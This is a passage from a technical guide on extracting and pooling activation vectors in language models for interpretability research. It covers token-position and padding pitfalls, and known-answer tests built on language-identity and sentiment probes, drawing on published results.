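The token's position causes most of this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put each token in a model's vocabulary first in the text and found that over 98% of them developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward step amplifies enormously. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this explanation by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself. Its vector also became extreme in all five models tested, including Pythia 1B, although the effect was weaker in Mistral 7B.

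Suppose one entry is 1,000 for the first token and 1 for every other token. The masked average is 1,005 / 6 = 167.5 for the six-token text and 1,019 / 20 ≈ 51 for the 20-token text. This gap comes only from the texts' lengths, and it would be far larger than any difference in the other entries. If positive reviews in a dataset are shorter than negative ones, a difference of means will mostly point along this entry, so the "sentiment direction" will measure length.

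Plotting only layer 0 and the final layer can miss the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues traced the extreme values to the fourth and fifth of 28 layers, and the last two layers cancelled them. The values therefore remain in the middle layers, where researchers most often look for concepts. The size of the effect also depends on the architecture. In a 7-billion-parameter model they trained, adding a second normalisation after each step, similar to Gemma-2's, cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520. It is therefore worth plotting the average norm at each position before choosing a pooling method.

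The usual remedy is to leave the first position out of the average, but if the model has no start token, this discards the first word of the text. TransformerLens adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. The extreme values then mostly fall on a token that has no content.

Unmasked padding on the left may distort an average even more. When Kiya and colleagues filled a text with copies of one token, Llama 3.2 3B developed massive activations at every position. When they inserted a different token, only the copies before it kept the extreme values. Left padding also begins a text with a run of identical tokens, so an average that includes them could contain 14 extreme vectors instead of one.

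### Start tokens that appear twice or not at all

Llama's tokenizer adds a start token by default, and so does its chat template, the pattern of markers that shows a chat model who is speaking. A script that applies the template and then tokenizes the result with default settings produces two start tokens. Every later token moves by one position, so a fixed index points to the token before the intended one.

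Programs that run models can introduce the same fault. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) applied each model's template themselves and passed the finished prompt to several of these programs. Ollama added another start token even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged, and LMDeploy did so for one model. Removing the extra token in Ollama raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a school mathematics test by 8.34 percentage points. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no start token. These results are for answers from models with at least 4 billion parameters, but an input that changes the answers this much must also change the activations behind them.

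A missing start token matters more in some models than in others. With a start token, the first position is a sink in 99% of the attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B and 98% of those of Mistral 7B, by Kiya and colleagues' measure. Without one, the figure is still 92% in Llama but only 3% in Mistral, so a researcher who forgets the token in Mistral is studying a model whose attention works quite differently.

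### Template tokens at the end of the prompt

In a chat model, the last token of the prompt usually belongs to the template. Qwen2.5's template follows the user's text with a marker that ends the turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break, so index −1 selects that final line break. This can be a sensible choice, since that token can attend to all of the user's text and comes just before the reply. But its vector may reflect the upcoming reply more than the user's text. Two experiments that use "the last token" are not comparable if one takes it from the end of the user's text and the other from the end of the template.

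The chat template distorts averages more. Besides its markers, Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system message unless the script supplies its own. The markers and default message total about 30 tokens, so the average for a six-token text would come mostly from the template. To avoid this, the script can build a second mask that selects only the user's text.

### From characters to tokens

Some experiments need the vector of a particular word. The researcher knows where the word is in the string, and the tokenizer can report which characters each token covers. In "The film was a delight.", the word "delight" covers characters 15 to 22, counting from 0 and excluding the end point. Many tokenizers attach the space to the following word, so the token covers 14 to 22. A script that accepts only tokens entirely inside the word will reject this token and may find nothing. A better rule accepts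 any token that starts before the word ends and ends after the word starts.

A word may also consist of several tokens, and then only the last can carry information about the whole word. Tokenizing the word separately and searching for the result is unreliable, because "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are different tokens. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the tokens of a joined prompt may not equal the tokens of its parts, and most off-by-one position errors come from a start token that the library added to a fragment. If a tokenizer cuts a long text to a maximum length, the "last token" comes from the middle of the text.

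Printing the selected tokens as text for a few dozen examples will reveal most of these faults. The sample should include the shortest and longest texts and some with accents or emoji, because a single emoji can take several tokens.

### The same text alone and in a batch

Padding faults have a more direct test. The script extracts the vector for a text on its own, then extracts it again with the text in a batch, and compares the two. They should agree within a small tolerance:

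difference = ‖h(batch) − h(alone)‖ / ‖h(alone)‖

The batch must contain texts of very different lengths, and the comparison must include the short ones, because the longest text has no padding and will pass even if the code is wrong. Each text must have no padding when it is run alone. If the tokenizer pads everything to a fixed length, both runs will read the same wrong token and agree.

The comparison should allow small differences, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order for a batch. Pape and colleagues processed one text at a time for this reason, and saw slight numerical shifts in two programs when they tried batches of four. As a rule of thumb, a difference above 0.0001 in float32 needs an explanation, while rounding in 16-bit formats can produce differences of around 1%. Padding faults usually cause much larger differences. In the example above, the average without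 the mask is 58% too low. If the vectors contain massive activations, the script should also compare the remaining entries separately, because one huge entry can hide errors in the rest.

This test catches code that reads a padding token at index −1, averages that include padding, a missing attention mask when padding is on the left, and wrong position numbers in GPT-2. It can't catch a doubled start token, a template token or a word matched to the wrong tokens, because these affect the text in the same way both times.

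### What a full stop reveals

Vicidomini's experiments on truth show how much can depend on the last token. He used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and read the vector at the last token. If the sentence ends with that word, the two vectors belong to different tokens, and their difference reflects both the truth of the statement and the identity of the word. If a full stop follows, both vectors belong to the full stop, so any difference between them must have come from earlier in the sentence through attention.

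Vicidomini measured an AUC of 0.500 at layer 0 with the full stop. Without it, the AUC averaged 0.534 over six models, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549. That is a weak signal, since guessing gives an AUC with a standard deviation of about 0.026 on 250 pairs.

The effect at the layers of interest was much clearer. Vicidomini compares a linear probe, which can use all dimensions, with the single direction along which the differences within pairs are largest. The gap between their AUCs indicates how much of the truth signal lies outside that direction. It averaged 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it, and in one model it vanished. A researcher who left out the full stop would have concluded that truth is one-dimensional in every model, when the direction mostly reflected the final word. The truth directions from the two versions were more than 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of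 0.474.

Reading activations at the full stop also makes layer 0 a test of the code that selects the token position. All scores at that layer should be tied, giving an AUC of exactly 0.5, so even 0.501 would mean that the script sometimes reads another token. This can happen even when the indexing is correct, because some tokenizers merge a full stop with a preceding bracket or quotation mark.

A script that reads padding for every text will also get an AUC of exactly 0.5, so that result doesn't prove that the token is the full stop. It is safer to compare the stored vector with the full stop's row in the embedding matrix. In Llama and Qwen the two should be identical. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by a constant, so only the direction will match. GPT-2 adds the position vector, which the script must subtract first. The same comparison works for any text, because the matching row identifies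 the token that the script read.

Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations like those of the first token, which leaves their normalised vectors almost the same in every text. This doesn't seem to have distorted Vicidomini's results. When he rescaled every difference to the same length in four models and recomputed the direction, it barely changed (cosine similarities of 0.966 to 0.984), and the AUC changed by at most 0.016. If a few extreme full stops had dominated the original direction, the changes would have been larger.

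### Reading a text or generating one

Token position often changes along with other parts of the method. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared two ways of obtaining emotion vectors. In one, the model reads a finished passage and the script saves the activation at the last token. In the other, the model writes a story about the emotion and the script saves the activation at the token halfway through. The vectors from writing were more distinct from one another in all seven comparisons. For SmolLM2 1.7B, their average cosine similarity was 0.357, against 0.665 for reading. But the methods also differed in the texts, the number of texts and the token position, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

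In his later study, Jeong asked whether the two methods arrange the emotions in the same way. He compared the pattern of similarities between emotions and found correlations of 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. He then compared two versions of the writing method that differed in eight settings:

- five prompt templates or one
- ten samples or one
- always choosing the likeliest next token or choosing at random
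- a limit of 256 or 100 new tokens
- the middle or the last token of the generated text
- the middle layer or the best layer
- with or without the chat template
- subtracting the average of neutral texts or the average over all emotions

The two versions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama. Jeong changed all eight settings together and points out that he can't tell which mattered most. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a single sample per emotion gives a rough estimate. The paper also describes one version as 8-bit in one place and 16-bit in another, so the number format may have contributed. The result shows that "we extracted emotion vectors from generated text" is too vague a description for anyone to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't show that moving from the middle token to the last one would scramble the vectors. For a known-answer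 test, it is best to copy every setting from a published result and then change one at a time.

### Last token or average

Even with correct code, the last token and the average can give different results. The last token can attend to the entire text, but the model may not have moved the relevant information there. Its activation also has to help predict the next word, so it may keep little trace of something said 300 words earlier. An average includes the tokens where the information first appeared, but also many that can't contain it, such as the four before "delight" in the example sentence.

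As a simple model, suppose that k of a text's T tokens carry the concept equally strongly, that the last token is one of them, and that the noise in each token is independent. Compared with reading only the last token, averaging multiplies the signal by k/T and the noise by 1/√T, so it multiplies the separation between the classes by k/√T. For a text of 20 tokens, averaging is better if at least five tokens carry the concept. If only two do, a separation of 2 standard deviations falls to 0.89, and the best possible AUC falls from 0.92 to about 0.74. Real tokens share much of their noise, so averaging helps less than this model predicts.

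Averaging also brings back the problem that reading only the full stop avoided. The average for "The Sun is a star." includes the vector for "star", so the word's identity affects the result at every layer. At layer 0 the average is a mean of word embeddings, which can separate many classes by vocabulary, so the expected AUC there is no longer 0.5.

For a first run on a small model, it is easy to save both the average activation and the last token's activation, along with the token numbers and the mask. If the average works and the last token doesn't, the script may be reading padding or a template token, or the concept may be present only in the individual words. Comparing layer 0 with the embedding matrix can show which token the script read.

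## Language identity as the easiest test

The easiest concept to test is the language of a text. French and Thai sentences share almost no tokens, so their vectors differ at layer 0, before the model has computed anything. Nearly every token indicates the language, so in the simple model from the previous section, averaging over T tokens multiplies the separation between the two languages by almost √T. A separation of 1 standard deviation per token (an AUC of 0.76) becomes about 4.5 over 20 tokens (an AUC of 0.999).

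In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) studied the token embeddings of two older families of multilingual models. In XLM-RoBERTa, a linear classifier separated tokens by writing system with an average accuracy of 99.2%. In mT5, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.61 writing systems on average, and many of these neighbours were translations of the token. A test that relies on distances between embeddings could therefore do worse on mT5, even though the languages use different tokens.

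### Two hundred languages in Llama 3.2 1B

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran sentences through Llama 3.2 1B, averaged the vectors of the real tokens, and standardised the averages at each of the 16 layers.

Their first experiment used 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. The three versions have the same content, so differences in topic can't reveal the language. For each language, Martins and Dunn averaged all the sentence vectors to get a centroid, then checked which centroid was nearest to each sentence. At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences in every language were nearest to their own centroid. The lowest figure at any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. With transcripts of TED talks, the lowest was 92.1%, for French at layer 3.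 The centroids included the sentences under test, but a single sentence has almost no influence on an average of 400,000.

They also trained a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish about 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences per language and holding out a fifth of the data. They report F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier correctly identifies with the share of its guesses for that language that are right. The maximum F1 is 1.

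| Layer | Average over all languages | Spanish | Galician | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The gap between Thai and Hindi comes from their scripts. Thai is the only language in the dataset that uses the Thai script, so a few characters are enough to identify it. Hindi shares the Devanagari script with several other languages in the dataset, and the classifier confused it with them. Official support doesn't explain the gap, since both are among the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports.

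Hindi even scored below the average for all 200 languages, most of which Llama doesn't support. Yet telling Hindi from Thai would be trivial. The score therefore depends much more on which other languages are in the test than on how well the model handles the language.

### How pooling and the classifier change the result

*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-0.5B with averaged token vectors. The test used a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier compares each text with 200 reference sentences in each of 204 languages and picks the most common language among the 256 closest sentences. The table shows F1 in percent on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into all of these languages.

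| Classifier | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |

The linear probe's score hardly changes from layer to layer, but the nearest-neighbour score drops sharply in the middle layers. Lopo and colleagues attribute the drop to translations having similar vectors in those layers. The average cosine similarity between translations was 0.59 in the first layer, 0.92 in the middle layer and 0.37 in the last.

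The first token may also contribute to the drop. The average includes it, and if its vector has as large a norm as in larger Qwen models, it would raise the similarity between all texts, regardless of meaning. A linear probe can learn to give the few entries responsible little weight, but a nearest-neighbour classifier has no learned weights to adjust. Repeating the test without the first token would show how much of the drop remains.

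Researchers disagree about whether middle layers are language-neutral. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared several methods on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the answer depends on both the method and the model. In OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English, the vectors of different languages stayed apart through nearly all layers. In Llama-2, they mixed early and separated again later. A dip in language separation in the middle layers is therefore no reason to suspect the code.

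Lopo and colleagues compared pooling methods only on LaBSE, a model trained to give translations similar vectors. In its last layer, a linear probe scored 70.9% on averaged token vectors but 30.0% on the first token's vector. The comparison doesn't apply to Qwen, because every token in LaBSE can attend to the whole text, while Qwen's first token can attend only to itself. For a model closer to Qwen, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that language vectors computed from averages steered the model better than vectors from the last token, which is often punctuation.

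A probe can identify the language almost perfectly from the last token's vector. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained such probes to distinguish five languages in six models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The probes averaged 18 to 20% at layer 0 and 93 to 99.8% at layer 1. Kim and Lee conclude that the first block separates the languages.

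A simpler explanation is the choice of token. Layer 0 scores must be at chance if every text ends in the same token, as with Vicidomini's full stops. Layer 0 accuracy was exactly 20.0% for each of the five languages in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0, 20 or 40% in a model derived from it. We would expect these scores if the vector was constant, each probe gave every text the same label, and the scores were averaged over five runs.

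The constant token was more likely padding or another special token than a full stop, because Chinese normally uses a different full stop from the other four languages. If so, these probes identified the language with 99.8% accuracy from a token with no content of its own.

Accuracy varies more across layers when the test uses a single token from a random position. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) used one random token from each sentence to test BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. Accuracy started at 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. Low accuracy in the first layer is unsurprising, because a random token may be a number, a name or a fragment that several languages share.

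### The same language in another script

A probe that separates Hindi from English could be detecting the language or only the alphabet. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by converting sentences in many languages to Latin letters. They then searched Llama-3.2-1B for language-associated units, which are active mostly in one language. These units were either neurons in the feed-forward layers or features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler parts.

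The overlap between two sets of units here is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 100 units with 40 in common have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. The overlap between the original and romanised versions of a language was typically below 0.3. The overlap with English was near zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the units. For neurons, the overlap between the two scripts peaked around layer 9, at only about 0.3.

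Shuffling the words of each sentence mattered much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap with the units for normal text often exceeded 0.7. The units evidently respond more to characters and vocabulary than to word order.

Verma and colleagues found the same separation in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which translate romanised text fairly well, so it probably doesn't arise only because small models have seen too little romanised text to recognise the language. However, their method counts only the most selective units. A linear probe uses all dimensions, so it might still find a direction that both scripts share. Researchers can check this by training a probe on Hindi in its own script and testing it on romanised Hindi.

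Models also separate languages that share a script, so script can't fully explain the separation. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, computed a direction that separates two languages and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote a reply. In Qwen 3.5-2B, this changed English replies to Chinese, with 99.4% Chinese characters at one layer, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. The method also worked between English and Spanish, and in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although random directions caused some switching in Llama's late layers.

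A language-identity probe can therefore draw on script, vocabulary and information that affects which language the model writes. This is useful for checking code, because the probe can succeed using any of the three. For the same reason, its success should not be cited as evidence that the model has an abstract concept of Hindi.

### What the easy version can detect

Suppose a pipeline averages activations over the tokens of each English or Thai text, and a linear probe on the resulting vectors scores near 0.5. The difference between the two languages is too obvious for the model to miss, so the pipeline almost certainly has a serious bug. The labels may be in a different order from the vectors, or the script may have saved the same vector for every text.

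Because the expected AUC is almost exactly 1, the score also gives a rough estimate of how many texts have the wrong label. Suppose the probe separates the languages perfectly, but a share e of the held-out texts in each class carries the other class's label. A pair with two correct labels is in the right order, a pair with two wrong labels is in reverse order, and a pair with one wrong label contains two texts in the same language, so its order is random:

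AUC = (1 − e)² + ½ · 2e(1 − e) = 1 − e

An AUC of 0.95 therefore suggests that about 5% of the labels are wrong. That could happen if the labels in one batch in ten no longer matched the activations, since a random label is still right half the time. With a subtler concept, a score of 0.95 would look like a success.

A pass reveals little about whether the code read the right layer or position. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average F1 varies by only 0.03 across the 16 layers, so the test would miss code that reads the wrong one. Most positions work too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a few internal features for each language that are active on 50 to 100% of its tokens. The exceptions are mostly at the start of a text, where the language is still unclear. Kim and Lee's results suggest that even padding may be good enough.

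The texts should also be shuffled before extraction. Otherwise, a script that copies one vector to every text in a batch can still pass.

### Harder versions

Choosing two similar languages with the same script may not make the test much harder. Martins and Dunn could separate Spanish and Portuguese at every layer using averaged vectors, even though the two languages share up to 85% of their vocabulary as cognates, words with a common origin. Cognates often have different spellings, and a few common words such as "y" and "e" (both meaning "and") are enough to identify the language.

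Using translations of the same sentences is good practice for any pair of languages because it removes differences in topic. If the English texts were film reviews and the French ones were speeches, a probe could succeed on subject matter alone. All translations of a sentence must then be on the same side of the train-test split. These controls make a pass easier to interpret, but a probe can still identify the language from its vocabulary.

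To make the test much harder, the researcher must have the script read the same tokens in both classes. One option is Vicidomini's method of reading only a final full stop, which should give an AUC of exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and a higher AUC in later layers. Chinese wouldn't work unless the researcher replaced its full stop.

Another option is to use sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese. Martins and Dunn collected 70, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Without context, these sentences have no correct answer, so they can't serve as a known-answer test on their own. At layer 1, 85% of them were nearest to the Portuguese centroid, but at layer 11, 99% were nearest to the Spanish centroid.

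When a sentence's language is ambiguous, a sentence placed before it can supply the expected answer. Martins and Dunn put a Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each ambiguous one, ran both through the model together, and averaged only the tokens of the ambiguous sentence, so any change in the average must come from the context. They found that the added sentence generally moved the average towards its own language. The movement was smallest in the first and last layers, and Portuguese context had more effect than Spanish.

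Their design needs some changes before it can serve as a test of extraction code:

- **Compare two contexts.** Martins and Dunn compared each sentence with and without context. But "Este" at the start of a text and " Este" after another sentence are usually different tokens, so the vectors can differ even at layer 0. Comparing Spanish context with Portuguese context avoids this.
- **Vary the added sentences.** Their printed examples use the same Spanish sentence and the same Portuguese sentence every time, and the two have different meanings. A probe could learn to recognise those two sentences instead of the languages. It's better to use many translated pairs and keep some of them for testing.
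- **Select the tokens by character position.** As before, counting the tokens of the added sentence separately is unreliable.

In Llama and Qwen, the two averages should then be identical at layer 0, giving an AUC of exactly 0.5. In GPT-2, this also requires the added sentences to have the same number of tokens. A higher AUC at layer 0 means that the average includes tokens from the added sentence. If the AUC stays at 0.5 in every layer, the context did not affect the tokens' activations, perhaps because the script ran the ambiguous sentence alone. An AUC that starts at 0.5 and then rises is good evidence that the script selected the right tokens and that the model processed the text as a whole.

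Two of the seven printed examples are not quite ambiguous, because "continua" and "humanitária" are Portuguese spellings (Spanish has "continúa" and "humanitaria"). This matters for claims about which language the model prefers, but not for a comparison between two contexts, because the sentence is the same in both.

The choice of scoring method matters more for these short texts. At layer 15, all of Martins and Dunn's short test strings were nearest to the French centroid, including the Spanish and Portuguese ones. At the same layer, over 99% of the parliamentary sentences were nearest to their own language's centroid. Something other than language, possibly length, had shifted all the short strings in the same direction.

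On average, the Spanish strings were still closer to the Spanish centroid than the Portuguese or French strings were. An AUC compares texts with each other, so a shift that affects all of them equally would not change it. A nearest-centroid test would have failed a working pipeline. Researchers who use centroids should compute them from the same kind of text as the test strings.

### Monolingual models and languages with little training data

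Models such as GPT-2 and Pythia were trained mostly on English text. The easy version of the test will probably still work on them, because their tokenizers split French into different tokens than English, and often into more tokens. A pass confirms that the vectors and labels match, even if the model can barely process French. The harder versions may fail on the same model even when the code is correct, because they require the model to carry information about the language from one token to another.

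Languages with little training data raise a similar problem. Lopo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on NusaX, a dataset of mostly regional Indonesian languages. At the middle layer, the linear probe scored 87.1%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier scored only 25.1%. The researchers suggest that the model had seen little or no text in these languages. Many of the languages are closely related and share a script, which would make them hard to separate even if the model had seen more text.

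The safest test uses two languages that the model's developers list as supported and starts with a linear probe on averaged activations. For a model trained only on English, a concept that varies within English is a better choice for the harder tests.

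## Sentiment as a test

Sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, varies within a single language, so it suits models trained mostly on English. It is also harder to detect than language identity, because only a few words in a review express it and a "not" can reverse their meaning.

### One direction for positive and negative

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), added Gemma, Qwen, StableLM and Mistral models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

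They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with positive or negative words and saved the vector at the adjective. They then looked for the direction in five ways:

- the difference of means
- logistic regression
- k-means, which splits the vectors into two clusters without using labels
- principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most
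- distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction that most changes the model's prediction when its value is swapped between a positive and a negative text

The table compares the directions from the first layer by cosine similarity. Gemma and Qwen have no figures for principal component analysis.

| Model | Difference of means and logistic regression | Least similar pair of methods | Highest similarity to a random direction |
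|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.991 | 0.726 | 0.024 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 1.000 | 0.585 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.814 | 0.458 | 0.024 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.999 | 0.697 | 0.017 |
| StableLM 3B | 0.999 | 0.295 | 0.020 |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that all the methods approximate the same direction. This conclusion fits GPT-2 and Pythia better than StableLM, where the k-means and DAS directions have little similarity. The near-perfect agreement in the second column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights gives almost the same direction as the difference of means on any balanced dataset, whatever the concept.

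To find out whether the model uses the direction, they replaced a vector's value along it with the value from a text of opposite sentiment:

h′ = h − (v · h)v + (v · h*)v

Here h* is the vector from the other text. At the best layer of Pythia 1.4B, swapping along the difference of means reversed 81.8% of predictions on the template sentences, but only 17.4% on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film review sentences with human labels. DAS, which optimises for this effect, reversed 100% on the templates and 53.5% on SST, while a random direction reversed 0% and 0.6%.

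They also removed the differences between texts along the DAS direction, at every token and layer of Pythia 2.8B. Accuracy on SST sentences that the model had classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Sentiment collects at punctuation

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model stores sentiment at tokens that have none of their own. They call this summarization. They used short stories about two people with opposite attitudes. In one, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them. A separate sentence states each attitude, with a comma after "parties". Both men receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous".

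In an attention step, each token takes a weighted sum of vectors, called value vectors, from itself and earlier tokens. The experimenters kept the weights fixed and replaced some of the value vectors with those from a story in which Carl and Jack had swapped attitudes. They then measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell in Pythia 2.8B:

1. Replacing the vectors of the phrases before the commas, such as "Jack loves parties", reduced the preference by 38%. The commas and full stops kept their original vectors.
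2. Replacing only the vectors of the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%.
3. Replacing all of them reduced it by 75%.

Half of the effect therefore passed through punctuation. The share grew with distance. Inserting 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each statement about parties raised the effect of the full stops from 0.29 to 1.15 times that of the phrases.

On SST sentences, removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. Replacing each comma's entire vector with an average comma vector lowered it by 19, so nearly everything the model used from the commas lay along that one direction.

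To test token position, the script reads the comma or full stop after "awful" instead of "awful" itself, and the researcher checks whether sentiment is still readable. As with Vicidomini's full stops, the AUC in Llama and Qwen must be 0.5 at layer 0 and should rise in later layers. If the script reads one token too early, it gets the adjective, and the AUC at layer 0 is nearly 1. If it reads one token too late, it may get "and" in both classes, which also gives an AUC of 0.5 at layer 0, so the comparison with the embedding matrix is still necessary.

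The full stop is the earliest token that can contain information about the whole sentence, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out. But models differ in how much they depend on it. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on a reasoning task and set the vectors of some tokens to zero. In GPT-2, full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of 12 layers. The same was true in 1 of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The position test could still work for Gemma, since sentiment can be readable at a full stop even if the model doesn't need that token to answer well.

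A larger gap in the evidence is that Tigges and colleagues did not measure the effect of commas in any model smaller than Qwen 1.8B. In GPT-2 small, they found that sentiment collected at a later "movie" token instead. For models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, it is therefore reasonable to infer from the larger models that the sentiment test will succeed at punctuation, but this is only an inference.

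### Results on small models in 2026

Khan, Ather and colleagues provide the most useful reference scores in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026), which covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3B. They took 7,417 comments, each labelled with one of eight emotions, and averaged the vectors of the real tokens after every block. Each emotion's direction is its mean vector minus the average of the other seven emotions' means. Without using any sentiment labels, they chose the layer where these directions best recognised emotions in other texts, which was layer 14 in the 0.5B model and layer 18 in the 3B model.

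They then trained logistic regressions to predict sentiment at those layers. They trained one on the full averaged vector, another on only a text's scores along the eight emotion directions, and a control on scores along random directions. The control spanned seven dimensions because the eight emotion directions, by construction, span at most seven. The table gives the AUC on SST-2, the two-class version of the treebank, and on tweets from the TweetEval collection.

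| Input to the probe | 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.5B, tweets | 3B, SST-2 | 3B, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Eight emotion scores | 0.898 | 0.958 | 0.868 | 0.961 |
| Random directions | 0.695 | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.753 |

In the 0.5B model, the probe on the full vector classified 89.1% of SST-2 sentences correctly. The model's own answers were correct for 86 to 89% of sentences, depending on the prompt. A low pass mark is unreliable because a probe can reach an AUC of 0.7 from a few random projections, as the bottom row shows.

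The study also shows how a correct pipeline can fail. In the 0.5B model, a single direction accounted for 99.74% of the variance among the averaged vectors of neutral comments, probably because the averages included the first token's extreme vector.

Removing the dominant variation raised the average AUC for recognising emotions across all layers from 0.616 to 0.883. It also raised the cosine similarity between the positive-minus-negative emotion direction and the SST-2 sentiment direction from 0.041 to 0.599. The scores of the trained sentiment probes barely changed. If a linear probe works on averaged Qwen vectors but the difference of means fails, the first thing to try is leaving out the first token.

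Older and smaller models score lower. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.885 on SST-2 at the middle layer of Pythia 410M. A probe trained on Pythia 70M and converted to the larger model's activation space without new labels reached 0.875.

Interventions are less suitable as a known-answer test because their results vary more. When Khan and colleagues removed the emotion directions from the 0.5B model, accuracy fell by 9.33 points on tweets but 1.50 on SST-2. They then scaled the removal so that it changed the activations only as much as removing random directions did. Accuracy then fell by 2.39 points more than with the random removal on tweets and 0.66 more on SST-2, and the SST-2 difference was not statistically significant. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026), removing a positive-negative direction from three models led to losses of 5.5 to 37.2 points, compared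 with at most 0.88 for random directions.

The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found such a difference for sentiment and truthfulness in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. A sentiment direction that fails to steer the model is therefore weak evidence of a bug in the extraction code.

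### Words that give the answer away

The main weakness of the test is that "awful" is already negative at layer 0. Tigges and colleagues clustered the layer 0 vectors of adjectives in GPT-2 small and applied the clusters to other words. They correctly classified all the held-out adjectives and 83% of the verbs. Holding out some vocabulary for testing is still worthwhile because it stops a probe from memorising individual words. But the probe can still classify new words from their embeddings, since the embeddings of positive words resemble one another.

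Real reviews have the same problem. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained sentiment probes on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. In a 124-million-parameter model, accuracy was 80.9% at layer 0 and peaked at 84.7%. Layer 0 may be the first block rather than the embeddings, but either way the probes could detect most of the sentiment before most of the layers had run, so code that saved the same early layer 24 times could pass a test on ordinary reviews.

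Some shortcuts come from the dataset. SST includes labels for the phrases within each sentence, so a random split can put a phrase in the training set and its full sentence in the test set. Reviews may contain their own rating, such as "two stars". In word lists, negative adjectives may split into more tokens than positive ones because of prefixes like "un-". In GPT-2, the extra tokens move the full stop to a later position, which makes the class readable at layer 0.

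### Designs that hide the answer

**Negation.** "The film was really good" and "The film was not bad" are positive, while "The film was really bad" and "The film was not good" are negative. Each class contains "good", "bad", "really" and "not" once, so the difference of means between the two classes' averaged vectors is zero at layer 0.

A linear probe can't rank these sentences at layer 0 either. Suppose "good" adds a to the score compared with "bad", and "really" adds b compared with "not". The positive sentences then score a + b and 0, and the negative ones score a and b. The AUC is 0.5 for any values of a and b. A threshold can still classify three of the four correctly, so accuracy would be misleading.

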